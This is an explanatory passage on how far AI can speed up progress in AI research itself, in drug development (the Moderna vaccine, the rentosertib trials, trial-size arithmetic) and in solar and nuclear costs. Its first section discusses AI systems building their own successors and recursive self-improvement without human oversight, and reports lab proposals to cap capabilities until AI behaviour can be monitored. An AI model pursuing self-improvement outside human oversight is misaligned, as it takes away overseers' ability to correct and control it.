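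It is hard to choose between the results because the data are poor. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company could run, so they admit that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". But if the first version were correct, accounting for the size of the training runs should not have changed the answer, and it changed it completely. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

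If the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor is below one, a fixed stock of computers caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An intelligence explosion could then happen only if each discovery made the next one easier to find. In that case human researchers could have started one without AI, and Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

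Laboratories could test this directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, with AI agents replacing people to reduce the cost. An even cheaper option is for a laboratory to ask its managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

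Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the loop is today. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and computing power stopped growing. They set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had each roughly tripled every year.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. By their figures, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. To make the next doubling possible, those points have to double research effort, so each point has to increase it by about 15%.

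The actual productivity gain seems to be lower than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

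Even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because labour is only one of the inputs to research. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Starting from this figure, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher could achieve, although others at METR disagree. A doubling would be only about 4% per point. But all these figures are averages over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues think each point now adds more than it used to, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

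An acceleration might also be brief. If AI can improve only some of the steps in training a model, the others soon limit progress, as in Jones's model. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check the result. So AI might keep getting better at optimising algorithms while improving much more slowly at other work, including the work needed to develop a medicine or run a power grid.

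Tadepalli raises a different objection to the standard model, in which enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. The model implies that some number of first-year computing students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible. Tadepalli separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

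An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware needs AI to improve in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do limit overall progress, as in the weak-link case. If only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates a return for each, and both have to exceed 1. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, because efficiency grew slightly faster than research staff did. The estimate for capability is 3.45, which Tadepalli based on the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete. Tadepalli estimates that each time this length doubles, AI can take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people.

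Both estimates are very uncertain. In a simulation that drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency had the lower return more consistently, in 80% of the draws, so how quickly AI gets cheaper to run may matter more than how quickly it learns new tasks.

Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests that experiments may be the biggest bottleneck. Tadepalli's result is therefore evidence about whether AI can replace researchers' thinking, but it can't settle whether the feedback loop would keep accelerating on today's computers.

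### What recent progress shows

AI is getting better at research tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours on a harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

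Models did worse where the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Tadepalli's capability estimate assumes that a model can do every research task up to a certain length, so it is too high if people still have to do some short tasks that need judgement.

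Cunningham and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Anthropic. In one comparison, its model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. But choosing the next step in a project is probably easier than inventing a useful project.

METR also studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that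 Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these findings.

The lack of a visible bottleneck is weaker evidence than it seems that computing power doesn't limit AI research. The world's computing capacity for AI has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and a laboratory that keeps adding chips may not notice how much it depends on them. Some of the speed-up in AI progress could also come from a single good idea. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

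*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the best support for the view that ideas matter more than computing power. In it, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities and that outsiders had overestimated how much computing power Anthropic was using. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

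Yet Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because laboratories find better algorithms by running experiments, which the computing figure for a model's training run does not include. "Algorithmic progress" therefore reflects experiments as well as reasoning. AI reasoning has also started to compete with experiments for the same machines. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

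Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware multiplies the computing power available for AI by 1.5 each year, rising investment multiplies it by 2.5, and better algorithms have the same effect as multiplying it by 3. Together, these gains are equivalent to about an elevenfold increase in computing power each year. If spending on new chips stopped growing, the increase would still be fast, at roughly 4.5-fold a year, provided that algorithms kept improving at the same rate with fewer new machines to test them on.

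### Full automation by 2028

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help. Mowshowitz thinks it could happen sooner. In November he wrote that a naive extrapolation of METR's results puts full self-improvement less than a year away, but he said the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear.

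Earlier forecasters were more cautious. In August 2025, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, how likely the growth of effective computing power was to triple by 2029. This measure counts better algorithms as well as more chips. The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. These forecasts predate the rapid progress of 2026, which is a reason to give them less weight now. They also concern a different event from Clark's. AI could take over all the work of AI research without speeding it up that much, if limited computing power or diminishing returns held it back.

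Much of the disagreement over Clark's date is about judgement. Laboratories train models by rewarding success, which works well when a computer can check the answer within minutes. It works less well for choosing a research direction, where the result may take months and people may disagree about whether it succeeded. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

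The optimists' best reply is that much of AI research has checkable results. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, noted that automated researchers could have found many of the past improvements in training data just by training models on different data and comparing them. If most future progress is of this kind, AI may need little judgement to produce it, but it would still need computers to run the comparisons.

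People may also decide to stop or slow the loop. Local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on their models' capabilities and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's measurements and wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

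## How new medicines get from design to approval

Researchers have to test a new drug on people and wait for the results, a constraint that mathematics and AI research mostly avoid. Trials normally run in three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dose, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. In phase 2, researchers look for signs that the drug works in patients, and in phase 3 they try to confirm this in a group large enough to convince a regulator. The dates of nearly every step are known for two recent medicines, a COVID-19 vaccine and a lung drug called rentosertib.

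### A vaccine designed in two days

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Within two days, the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on the design of a vaccine. The vaccine uses messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Cells follow the instructions and make the spike protein found on the virus's surface, and the immune system learns to recognise it.

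| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 January | Moderna finishes the design | 0 |
| 7 February | Moderna finishes the first batch for trials | 25 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives the vaccine | 63 |
| 27 July | Phase 3 begins | 196 |
| 30 November | Moderna reports the main result and applies for authorisation | 322 |
| 18 December | US regulator authorises emergency use | 340 |

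The design took less than 1% of this time, so a superintelligence that did it instantly would have saved two days. The design also depended on much older experiments. By 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had worked out how to stop the immune system from attacking injected RNA, and researchers studying a related coronavirus later found two small changes that hold the spike protein in the right shape.

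Trials took most of the remaining time. About 30,000 people took part in phase 3, and half received a placebo. Everyone had two injections four weeks apart. The researchers started counting cases two weeks after the second injection, and then had to wait for people to catch the virus. By late November 196 volunteers had fallen ill, 185 of them in the placebo group. The result had been clear two weeks earlier, with 90 cases in the placebo group and 5 in the vaccine group, but the regulator also wanted two months of safety data after the second injection for at least half of the volunteers.

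Manufacturing took longer still. Moderna started making doses before it knew whether the vaccine worked, and in August 2020 the US government agreed to pay about $1.5 billion for the first 100 million. The company still had only about 20 million ready for the United States at the end of December 2020. It shipped roughly 800 million in 2021, so most people who received the vaccine had to wait for their doses to be made.

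Amodei writes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months and arguably should have done so in about two. Nine months is roughly the time from the first injection to the emergency authorisation; Moderna's full approval came only in January 2022. If regulators had decided two months after the first injection, there would have been only two or three weeks after the volunteers had built up immunity, too little time for enough of them to catch the virus by chance. Researchers would have had to infect volunteers deliberately, or regulators would have had to accept antibody levels as proof that the vaccines worked. Both were possible, but each required a decision about how much risk to accept, which more reasoning could only have informed.

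### A lung drug found with AI

Rentosertib is a better test of what AI can do for medicine, because AI was involved from the start. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and is eventually fatal. Existing drugs slow the damage but don't reverse it.

Insilico Medicine, the company behind rentosertib, used AI to search biological data and published research for a protein that a drug might block. The top result was TNIK, which cancer researchers already knew but nobody had targeted for fibrosis. A generative AI system then proposed molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) reports that getting from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months. *AI Meets IPF*, the company's own account, puts the time from the start of the project to the first tests in people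 at 30 months. It also reports that Insilico takes an average of 13 months from starting a project to naming a candidate, compared with two and a half to four years for the industry. The speed-up in design therefore seems real, although these are the company's own figures.

After phase 1 trials in healthy people, Insilico ran a small phase 2a trial of rentosertib at 22 sites in China. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. They randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. The trial mainly tested safety. Depending on the dosing schedule, 72% to 83% of patients on rentosertib had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on the placebo. Liver damage and diarrhoea were the most common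 reasons for stopping treatment.

A secondary result drew attention: the change in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a full breath, which doctors use to follow the disease. It rose by an average of 98 ml in the 18 patients on the highest single dose and fell by 20 ml in the 17 on the placebo. AJMC's *AI Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* noted that the quality-of-life measures were largely inconclusive.

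The gap of about 119 ml is encouraging but weak evidence. Combining the margins of error that Xu and colleagues gave for each group suggests that the true difference could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 240 ml. The gap also comes from the group with the largest gain out of three, and picking the best of several results tends to exaggerate the effect. The trial showed that AI can design a molecule that most patients tolerate for 12 weeks, but whether TNIK is the right target is still an open question. McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, therefore went too far in writing that the trial had answered whether AI can identify a target and design a molecule.

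The phase 3 trial of rentosertib should answer this question. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose. According to McTiernan, 320 patients at 47 centres in China take rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks, and the main measure is how much lung capacity they lose per year. Insilico's co-chief executive, Ren Feng, expects the result in 2029, according to an interview by 尹 (2026), *英矽智能联席CEO任峰：冲刺全球首个“十亿美元AI分子”*.

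Insilico started the project in 2019, so it will have taken about ten years if all goes well. Eliminating the 18 months of target-finding and design would have shortened the project by about 15%. A longer delay, of 25 months, separated the last phase 2a patient finishing in August 2024 from the first phase 3 patient starting.

### Why trials need so many patients

Patients get better or worse for many reasons besides the drug, and measurements vary too. In the phase 2a trial, two patients' lung readings differed by more than 600 ml between two visits before treatment began, five times the apparent effect of the drug. Only averaging over many patients can separate a modest effect from this much noise.

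Statisticians express the size of an effect as the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual patients vary. Call this standardised effect d. With n patients in each group, chance alone typically moves the measured difference by about √(2/n) on the same scale. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. For that, d has to be about 2.8 times the typical chance difference:

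d = 2.8 × √(2/n), which gives n ≈ 16 ÷ d²

Detecting a small effect of 0.2 therefore takes 16 ÷ 0.04 = 400 patients per group, while detecting a large effect of 0.8 takes 16 ÷ 0.64 = 25. Making a drug four times as effective cuts the size of the trial by a factor of 16.

By this rule, a trial with 18 patients per group could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.94 or larger. The difference between groups in the phase 2a trial was roughly 0.66, which would have needed about 37 patients per group. If Insilico splits the phase 3 patients equally, it will have 160 per group, enough to detect an effect of 0.32. The trial could therefore still detect the drug's effect if it is half as large as it appeared in phase 2a, and promising early results often shrink that much.

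The rule makes one of Amodei's arguments precise. He accepts that trials involve a lot of bureaucracy, but thinks much of the delay comes from evaluating drugs that barely work. He notes that the average new cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects. If AI produced drugs with much larger effects, trials could be far smaller and would fill sooner. Insilico took up to nine months to enrol 71 patients, so recruiting 50 instead of 800 could save years.

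However, the rule covers only whether a drug works. About 3,000 people have to take a drug, however effective it is, to give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. Regulators accept less safety data for a drug that treats a deadly disease than for a vaccine for healthy people, but they still require some. Prevention trials also need many people because most volunteers never get the disease. Moderna's vaccine worked extremely well but still needed a very large trial, because only about one in 80 people in the placebo group fell ill during the study.

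### Delays that better drugs or rules could remove

The design steps account for little of the difference between the vaccine's 11 months and the ten years rentosertib will probably take. Moderna had government money, regulators who reviewed data as they arrived, and factories that started production before the results were in. With the same support, rentosertib might have avoided much of its 25-month gap. Some of that time presumably went on analysing results, agreeing on a trial design with regulators, raising money and signing up 47 hospitals, none of which depends on how fast the disease progresses.

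Recruitment also varies by country. Insilico's similar phase 2a trial in the United States was still enrolling patients when the company published the Chinese results in 2025. Ren told 尹 that phase 1 trials run much faster in China than in the United States, and credited the efficiency of Chinese contract research companies. If he is right, some of the delay elsewhere comes from how countries organise trials, which they could fix with existing methods.

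How long a trial must run also depends on the disease. Patients on the placebo lost only about 20 ml of lung capacity in 12 weeks, so a trial has to run for much longer to show that a drug slows the loss. A drug that reversed the scarring might produce a visible gain within weeks, but patients would still need to know whether the gain lasts a year. Trials of drugs that prevent dementia or slow ageing could take decades.

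Researchers can sometimes shorten a trial by measuring a substitute for the final outcome, such as a protein in the blood that changes long before the patient's condition does. In the phase 2a trial, the level of one protein involved in making scar tissue fell most in the patients whose lungs improved. If such a marker reliably predicted how patients fare, a trial could take weeks. But researchers can establish that a marker is reliable only by following patients until the outcome is known. Amodei thinks reliable markers of ageing may be the most important thing still missing for extending life. He also concedes in a footnote that AI might double the human lifespan within a decade without anyone being able to tell yet.

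### Why better predictions matter more than faster screening

Most drugs fail, and this is the biggest source of waste, which faster trials would not fix. Ren puts the success rate for drugs aimed at entirely new targets at 1 to 5%, and says most would still fail even if AI raised that rate three- to fivefold. Because companies have to pay for the failures as well as the successes, choosing candidates better could save more than designing them faster.

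*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) tries to explain why drug research became so much less efficient. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research halved about every nine years, a nearly hundredfold fall in total. Meanwhile, research tools improved. A chemist in the 1990s could make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year as one in the early 1980s, and DNA sequencing had become over a billion times faster since the 1970s. If the number of ideas or compounds had been the limit, these tools should have made drugs cheaper to discover.

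Scannell and Bosley argue that the bottleneck is predictive validity, or how well laboratory results predict results in patients. They measure it as a correlation, where 1 means the laboratory test ranks compounds in exactly the order of their performance in patients and 0 means the test is useless. In their model, raising this correlation by 0.1 can help more than testing ten times, and sometimes even 100 times, as many compounds.

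A simplified version of the model shows how this happens. Suppose a company screens a large collection of compounds and keeps the top ten-thousandth. If the scores follow a bell curve, these compounds score on average about 4 standard deviations above the mean in the laboratory. With a correlation of 0.4, they will average only 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 standard deviations above the mean in patients. The company has two ways to improve this:

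- It can test 100 times as many compounds and keep only the top millionth. The average laboratory score rises to about 5, and the expected result in patients to 0.4 × 5 = 2.
- It can find a better laboratory test, with a correlation of 0.5. The same compounds as before then average 0.5 × 4 = 2.

Screening more candidates brings diminishing returns because extremely high scores are rare, and with a poor test, only a fraction of each gain in score carries over to the drug's real quality. These losses add up when a drug has to pass several tests. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a company with four tests in a row has to screen about 22 candidates for each real success if all the correlations are 0.9. If they are all 0.3, it has to screen about 739, and half of the drugs it selects will be failures.

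They suspect that the validity of models has fallen over time because good models are soon no longer needed. Once an animal or a cell culture predicts patients' responses well, researchers soon find drugs for that disease and move on. The remaining diseases are ones like Alzheimer's, for which researchers keep using poor models because they have nothing better.

This is a hypothesis, because the model shows only a possible cause of the decline. Tougher regulation or competition from good older drugs may also have contributed. Scannell and Bosley admit that nobody can measure predictive validity precisely, since that would mean giving large numbers of untested compounds to people. Some independent evidence suggests that predictive validity is low. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a finding that only about a third of highly cited animal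 studies led to randomised trials in people. It also reports that animal research on stroke has shown no sign of carrying over to patients, despite massive investment.

If Scannell and Bosley are right, greater intelligence would help most by making better predictions about patients. A smarter researcher might notice that a mouse model is misleading or combine weak clues from genetics and hospital records. But somebody has to check the predictions against what drugs do in people, and Scannell and Bosley count only about 1,000 approved drug molecules whose effects doctors can observe. Companies also have little reason to pay for better models, because a model is much harder to patent than a new molecule.

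### How AI-designed drugs have fared

Results so far fit the idea that AI is better at designing molecules than at choosing targets. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted the trials that AI-discovered drugs had completed by the end of 2023. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, tracked how often drugs across the whole industry moved on to the next stage between 2011 and 2020.

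| Phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Industry average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 29% |
| Phase 3 | No results by the end of 2023 | 58% |

Phase 1 mainly tests whether people tolerate the molecule, and AI-discovered drugs did clearly better there. Phase 2 is the first real test of whether the target matters in the disease. Four out of ten AI-discovered drugs succeeded, but ten is too small a sample to show whether they do better at this stage, since the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The comparison is also rough because the industry figures count a drug as a failure even if the company dropped it for lack of money.

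If the AI-discovered drugs kept these rates and then did as well as the average drug in phase 3 and in regulatory review, about 18% of those entering trials would reach the market, compared with 8% for the industry. Companies would have to test less than half as many drugs for each approval, but about four out of five drugs would still fail.

These figures also don't show how well AI does with new targets, since many of the drugs act on proteins that researchers already understood. Ren told 尹 that the AI-made drugs in phase 3 in the United States and Europe all imitate or improve on existing drugs. Rentosertib's trial will therefore be important evidence, although a single result can't establish a success rate.

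### Amodei's forecast for biology

Amodei forecasts that AI will bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He expects this progress to include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminating most cancer, preventing Alzheimer's and perhaps doubling the human lifespan.

His argument starts from the claim that a few discoveries drive most of biology. He estimates that there is about one major discovery a year, often a new way of measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and that together these account for more than half of all progress. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often, for these reasons:

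- A small number of researchers make most of them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck.
- Many could have come years earlier, because the necessary knowledge already existed.
- They often come from small projects that few people believed in, so large budgets do not seem to be the limit.
- Most do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

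*AI in Research & Development* (Jones, 2026), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, gives some support for the second point. Jones described a study of papers and patents which found that researchers' work has less impact the further they move from their own field, and that this penalty has grown since the 1970s. If useful combinations of ideas go unnoticed because no one person knows both fields, an AI trained on the literature of every field could find them. Jones cautioned that a promising idea is often only the beginning of a research project.

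Some of Amodei's other evidence is weaker than it looks. Researchers who make several major discoveries may be more skilful, but early success also brings them better laboratories and students. He also cites mRNA as a discovery delayed by lack of support from other scientists. Karikó already had the idea but spent years failing to win grants for it. Better judgement by grant reviewers would have helped her, but so would more money or a funding system that took more risks.

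The forecast for cancer also seems to require more than 100 years of progress at the current rate. Amodei says cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year and that a reduction of 95% or more seems possible. At 2% a year, the death rate would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% reduction would take almost 150. Part of the past decline came from people giving up smoking, and faster progress in biology would not repeat that part.

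The most serious objection concerns testing. Amodei himself doubts that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one. He thinks it could do so in five to ten years if a drug takes about a year from start to finish, many projects run in parallel, and each needs only a few attempts. But his example of a drug that took about a year is the COVID-19 vaccine, which drew on years of earlier research, received billions of dollars in funding, and was tested while the virus was infecting millions of people. In rentosertib's phase 3 trial, each patient's treatment alone lasts a year. If a new drug takes five years even with excellent AI, a decade allows only two successive attempts, because researchers must finish the first before they can use its results in the second.

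Running many projects at once would help, but each one needs laboratories, hospitals and patients. Experts at a Shanghai forum said the growing number of candidate drugs is already putting more pressure on laboratory testing and clinical trials, according to 金融界's *AI制药“快”与“慢”成行业焦点，英矽智能Rentosertib完成III期临床首例患者入组给药* (2026). A hundred trials the size of rentosertib's would need 32,000 patients with the same uncommon disease. Drugs with larger effects would need smaller trials, so the forecast depends heavily on AI producing much better drugs as well as more of them.

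Other readers think Amodei is too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the smartest people for five to ten years, and saw no argument for why it would stop there. A far more intelligent AI might predict so accurately which drugs will work that few trials would fail, and that would speed up medicine more than anything AI has done so far. Regulators would still have reason to ask for ordinary trials until the predictions had proved reliable, which would take years for diseases that progress slowly.

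## Solar panels and nuclear reactors after their invention

In 1954, engineers showed that two new sources of low-carbon electricity worked. Bell Laboratories in New Jersey demonstrated a silicon solar cell that converted about 6% of sunlight into electricity, and a small reactor at Obninsk, south-west of Moscow, began to supply a power grid. Since then, solar panels have become more than ten thousand times cheaper, while reactors in the United States have become several times more expensive. Both inventions already worked and mainly had to become cheap, whereas a new drug must go through trials, so their history is a good test of whether better reasoning can replace production experience.

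### Solar prices from the 1950s to 2026

Sellers price solar panels, or modules, by the watts they produce in full sunshine. Records from the 1950s are sparse, but the usual estimate is about $300 a watt, or roughly $2,000 in 2019 money, so satellites were among the few uses worth the price. Our World in Data gives prices of $106 a watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019. By late July 2026, Chinese factories were charging about $0.11 before shipping, according to *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026). Fazal (2026), in *Solar Panel Prices 2026*, reported higher prices of $0.14 to $0.25 in India and $0.30 in the United States, where tariffs raise the cost of imports.

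This fall roughly follows a learning curve, the pattern in which the cost of a product drops by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. For solar panels, the percentage is about 20:

cost = starting cost × 0.8^(number of doublings)

Each doubling of total production cuts the cost of solar panels by about 20%, so a tenfold rise, which is about 3.3 doublings, cuts it by about half (0.8^3.3 ≈ 0.48). The next halving takes another tenfold rise. That was easy when the industry made a few megawatts of panels a year, but today it would take a vast number of new factories and buyers.

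The curve doesn't explain why costs fall. Cheaper panels also sell better, so some of the causation runs from price to production. Research continued throughout the same decades, and the curve would look much the same if research alone had steadily lowered costs. Whether research or production lowered them matters here, because a clever designer might be able to replace the research but could hardly replace the production.

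Since 2019 prices have fallen faster than the curve predicts. On that curve, a drop from $0.38 to $0.11 would require total production to grow nearly 50-fold, but it has grown perhaps five- or sixfold. The two prices are not strictly comparable, because Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* uses European prices for recent years, while the 2026 figure is for Chinese exports. Some of the recent fall also comes from a glut of panels rather than better technology. Shanghai Metals Market's *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist* (2026) describes sellers clearing stock in July 2026, then trying to raise prices in August as their own costs went up.

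### What made the panels cheaper

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, tried to separate the causes of the fall in the cost of making solar panels. This cost fell from $29.07 a watt in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. They wrote an equation for it based on how factories make panels, and used data from those three years.

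Several aspects of solar panels improved at once, and their effects on cost multiply. If efficiency doubles while everything else that goes into a panel becomes half as expensive, the cost per watt falls to a quarter, and there is no obvious way to decide how much of that fall to attribute to each improvement. Kavlak and colleagues attributed it in proportion to the logarithm of each change, which in this example gives each improvement half.

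| What changed between 1980 and 2012 | Size of the change | Share of the cost decline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunlight converted to electricity | 8% to 15.2% | 23% |
| Materials other than silicon | About 85% cheaper for the same area | 21% |
| Price of silicon | $126 to $26 per kg | 16% |
| Silicon used | Wafers 0.5 mm thick to 0.18 mm, with less waste | 14% |
| Area of each wafer, the slice of silicon that becomes a cell | 90 to 243 cm² | 11% |
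| Yearly output of a typical factory | 1 to 1,000 megawatts | 11% |
| Share of output good enough to use | 75% to 95% | 7% |

The shares add up to 103% because one leftover item, the basic cost of running a factory, pushed costs up slightly.

Kavlak and colleagues then attributed 59% of the decline to research and development, 22% to economies of scale, and only 7% to learning by doing, meaning small improvements that come from repeating routine work. Most of the rest came from silicon, which the computer-chip industry had made cheaper. The name "learning curve" is therefore a little misleading for solar panels, since learning by doing explains little of the decline. Bigger factories accounted for 8% of the decline before 2001 and 36% afterwards.

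Governments created much of the market for solar panels. Some required electricity companies to buy solar power at a guaranteed high price (a feed-in tariff), and others required them to get a minimum share of their power from renewable sources. Kavlak and colleagues estimated that such policies were responsible for about 60% of the cost decline. They added the shares due to economies of scale, learning by doing and half of the research, assuming that companies did half the research and did so because they expected customers. If company research had achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, the policies would still account for roughly a third of the decline. The 60% figure also depends on attributing all the growth in factories to policy, though some customers would have bought panels anyway.

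In *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, Green (2019) objected that this method overlooks chance meetings of people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. Martin Green ran a leading solar laboratory in Australia, and one of his former students, Shi Zhengrong, returned to China to found Suntech, one of the country's first large panel makers. The cost equation includes factory size but doesn't explain why people built large factories, or why they built them in China. This is a fair criticism of any claim to have found the ultimate causes, but it doesn't change the estimate of how much the larger factories saved.

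### Why installation costs fell more slowly

Besides the panels, customers pay for people to design the system, obtain permits and fix the panels to a roof. According to MIT News' *To improve solar and other clean energy tech, look beyond hardware*, these "soft costs" now typically make up 35 to 64% of the total cost of an installation. That total has fallen by more than 99% since 1980, but better ways of doing this work contributed only 10 to 15% of the decline.

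In *Mechanisms of hardware and soft technology evolution*, Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues (2023) argue that better equipment reduces many costs at once, including soft ones. More efficient panels, for example, also save labor because a crew has fewer to mount, while a quicker permit saves money only on permits. Panel efficiency doubled between 1980 and 2017, which cut the cost of a system by 17%, and about 40% of that saving was in soft costs.

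The other reason is that better equipment spreads more easily. MIT's *Modeling Photovoltaics Innovation and Deployment Dynamics* (2020) explains that a panel's features hardly change after it leaves the factory, so every buyer gets the latest improvement. An installation crew's speed, however, depends on its experience and on the roof. Soft costs in Germany are about half those in the United States, and the countries that did well 20 years ago still do better today. American installers and officials could copy some German practices without inventing anything, so these costs probably don't stay high for lack of ideas. Some causes of low costs, such as low wages, are undesirable.

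### Why American reactors became more expensive

Nuclear engineers also expected costs to fall with experience, and published forecasts assume a drop of 1 to 10% with each doubling of capacity. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues examined 107 American plants and found that costs had more than doubled with each doubling of capacity, even excluding interest on loans.

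An average over all plants could hide savings on particular designs, so they also looked separately at the four standard designs that Americans had built most. For three of these designs, the first plant built was the cheapest, and for the fourth it was among the cheapest. Plants of the same design still differed in some details, which may have added to the cost.

Eash-Gates and colleagues compared 61 cost items for one type of nuclear plant from 1976 to 1987. Costs rose quickly even though the reactor design stayed the same. Indirect expenses such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings caused 72% of the increase. The compilers of the government database behind these figures blamed many new safety rules, design changes made during construction to meet them, rework, and the resulting low morale.

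To examine the causes more closely, Eash-Gates and colleagues chose the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. They found a different main cause in each of two periods:

- **1976 to 1987:** The dimensions stayed the same, but workers became less productive. The amount of steel installed per hour of labour fell by 40%, and the amount of concrete by half. Productivity fell five to six times faster than in American construction as a whole, with a sharp drop after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant. Surveys found that skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools or materials, or because too many crews were in the same place.
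- **1987 to 2017:** Engineers at the manufacturer Westinghouse redesigned the building so that natural air flow could cool the reactor in an emergency without an operator. For the air to flow, they had to separate the steel shell from the concrete around it. The steel then had to stand on its own, so they made it five times as thick. The new design allowed cheaper steel and faster assembly, but the extra material cost more than this saved.

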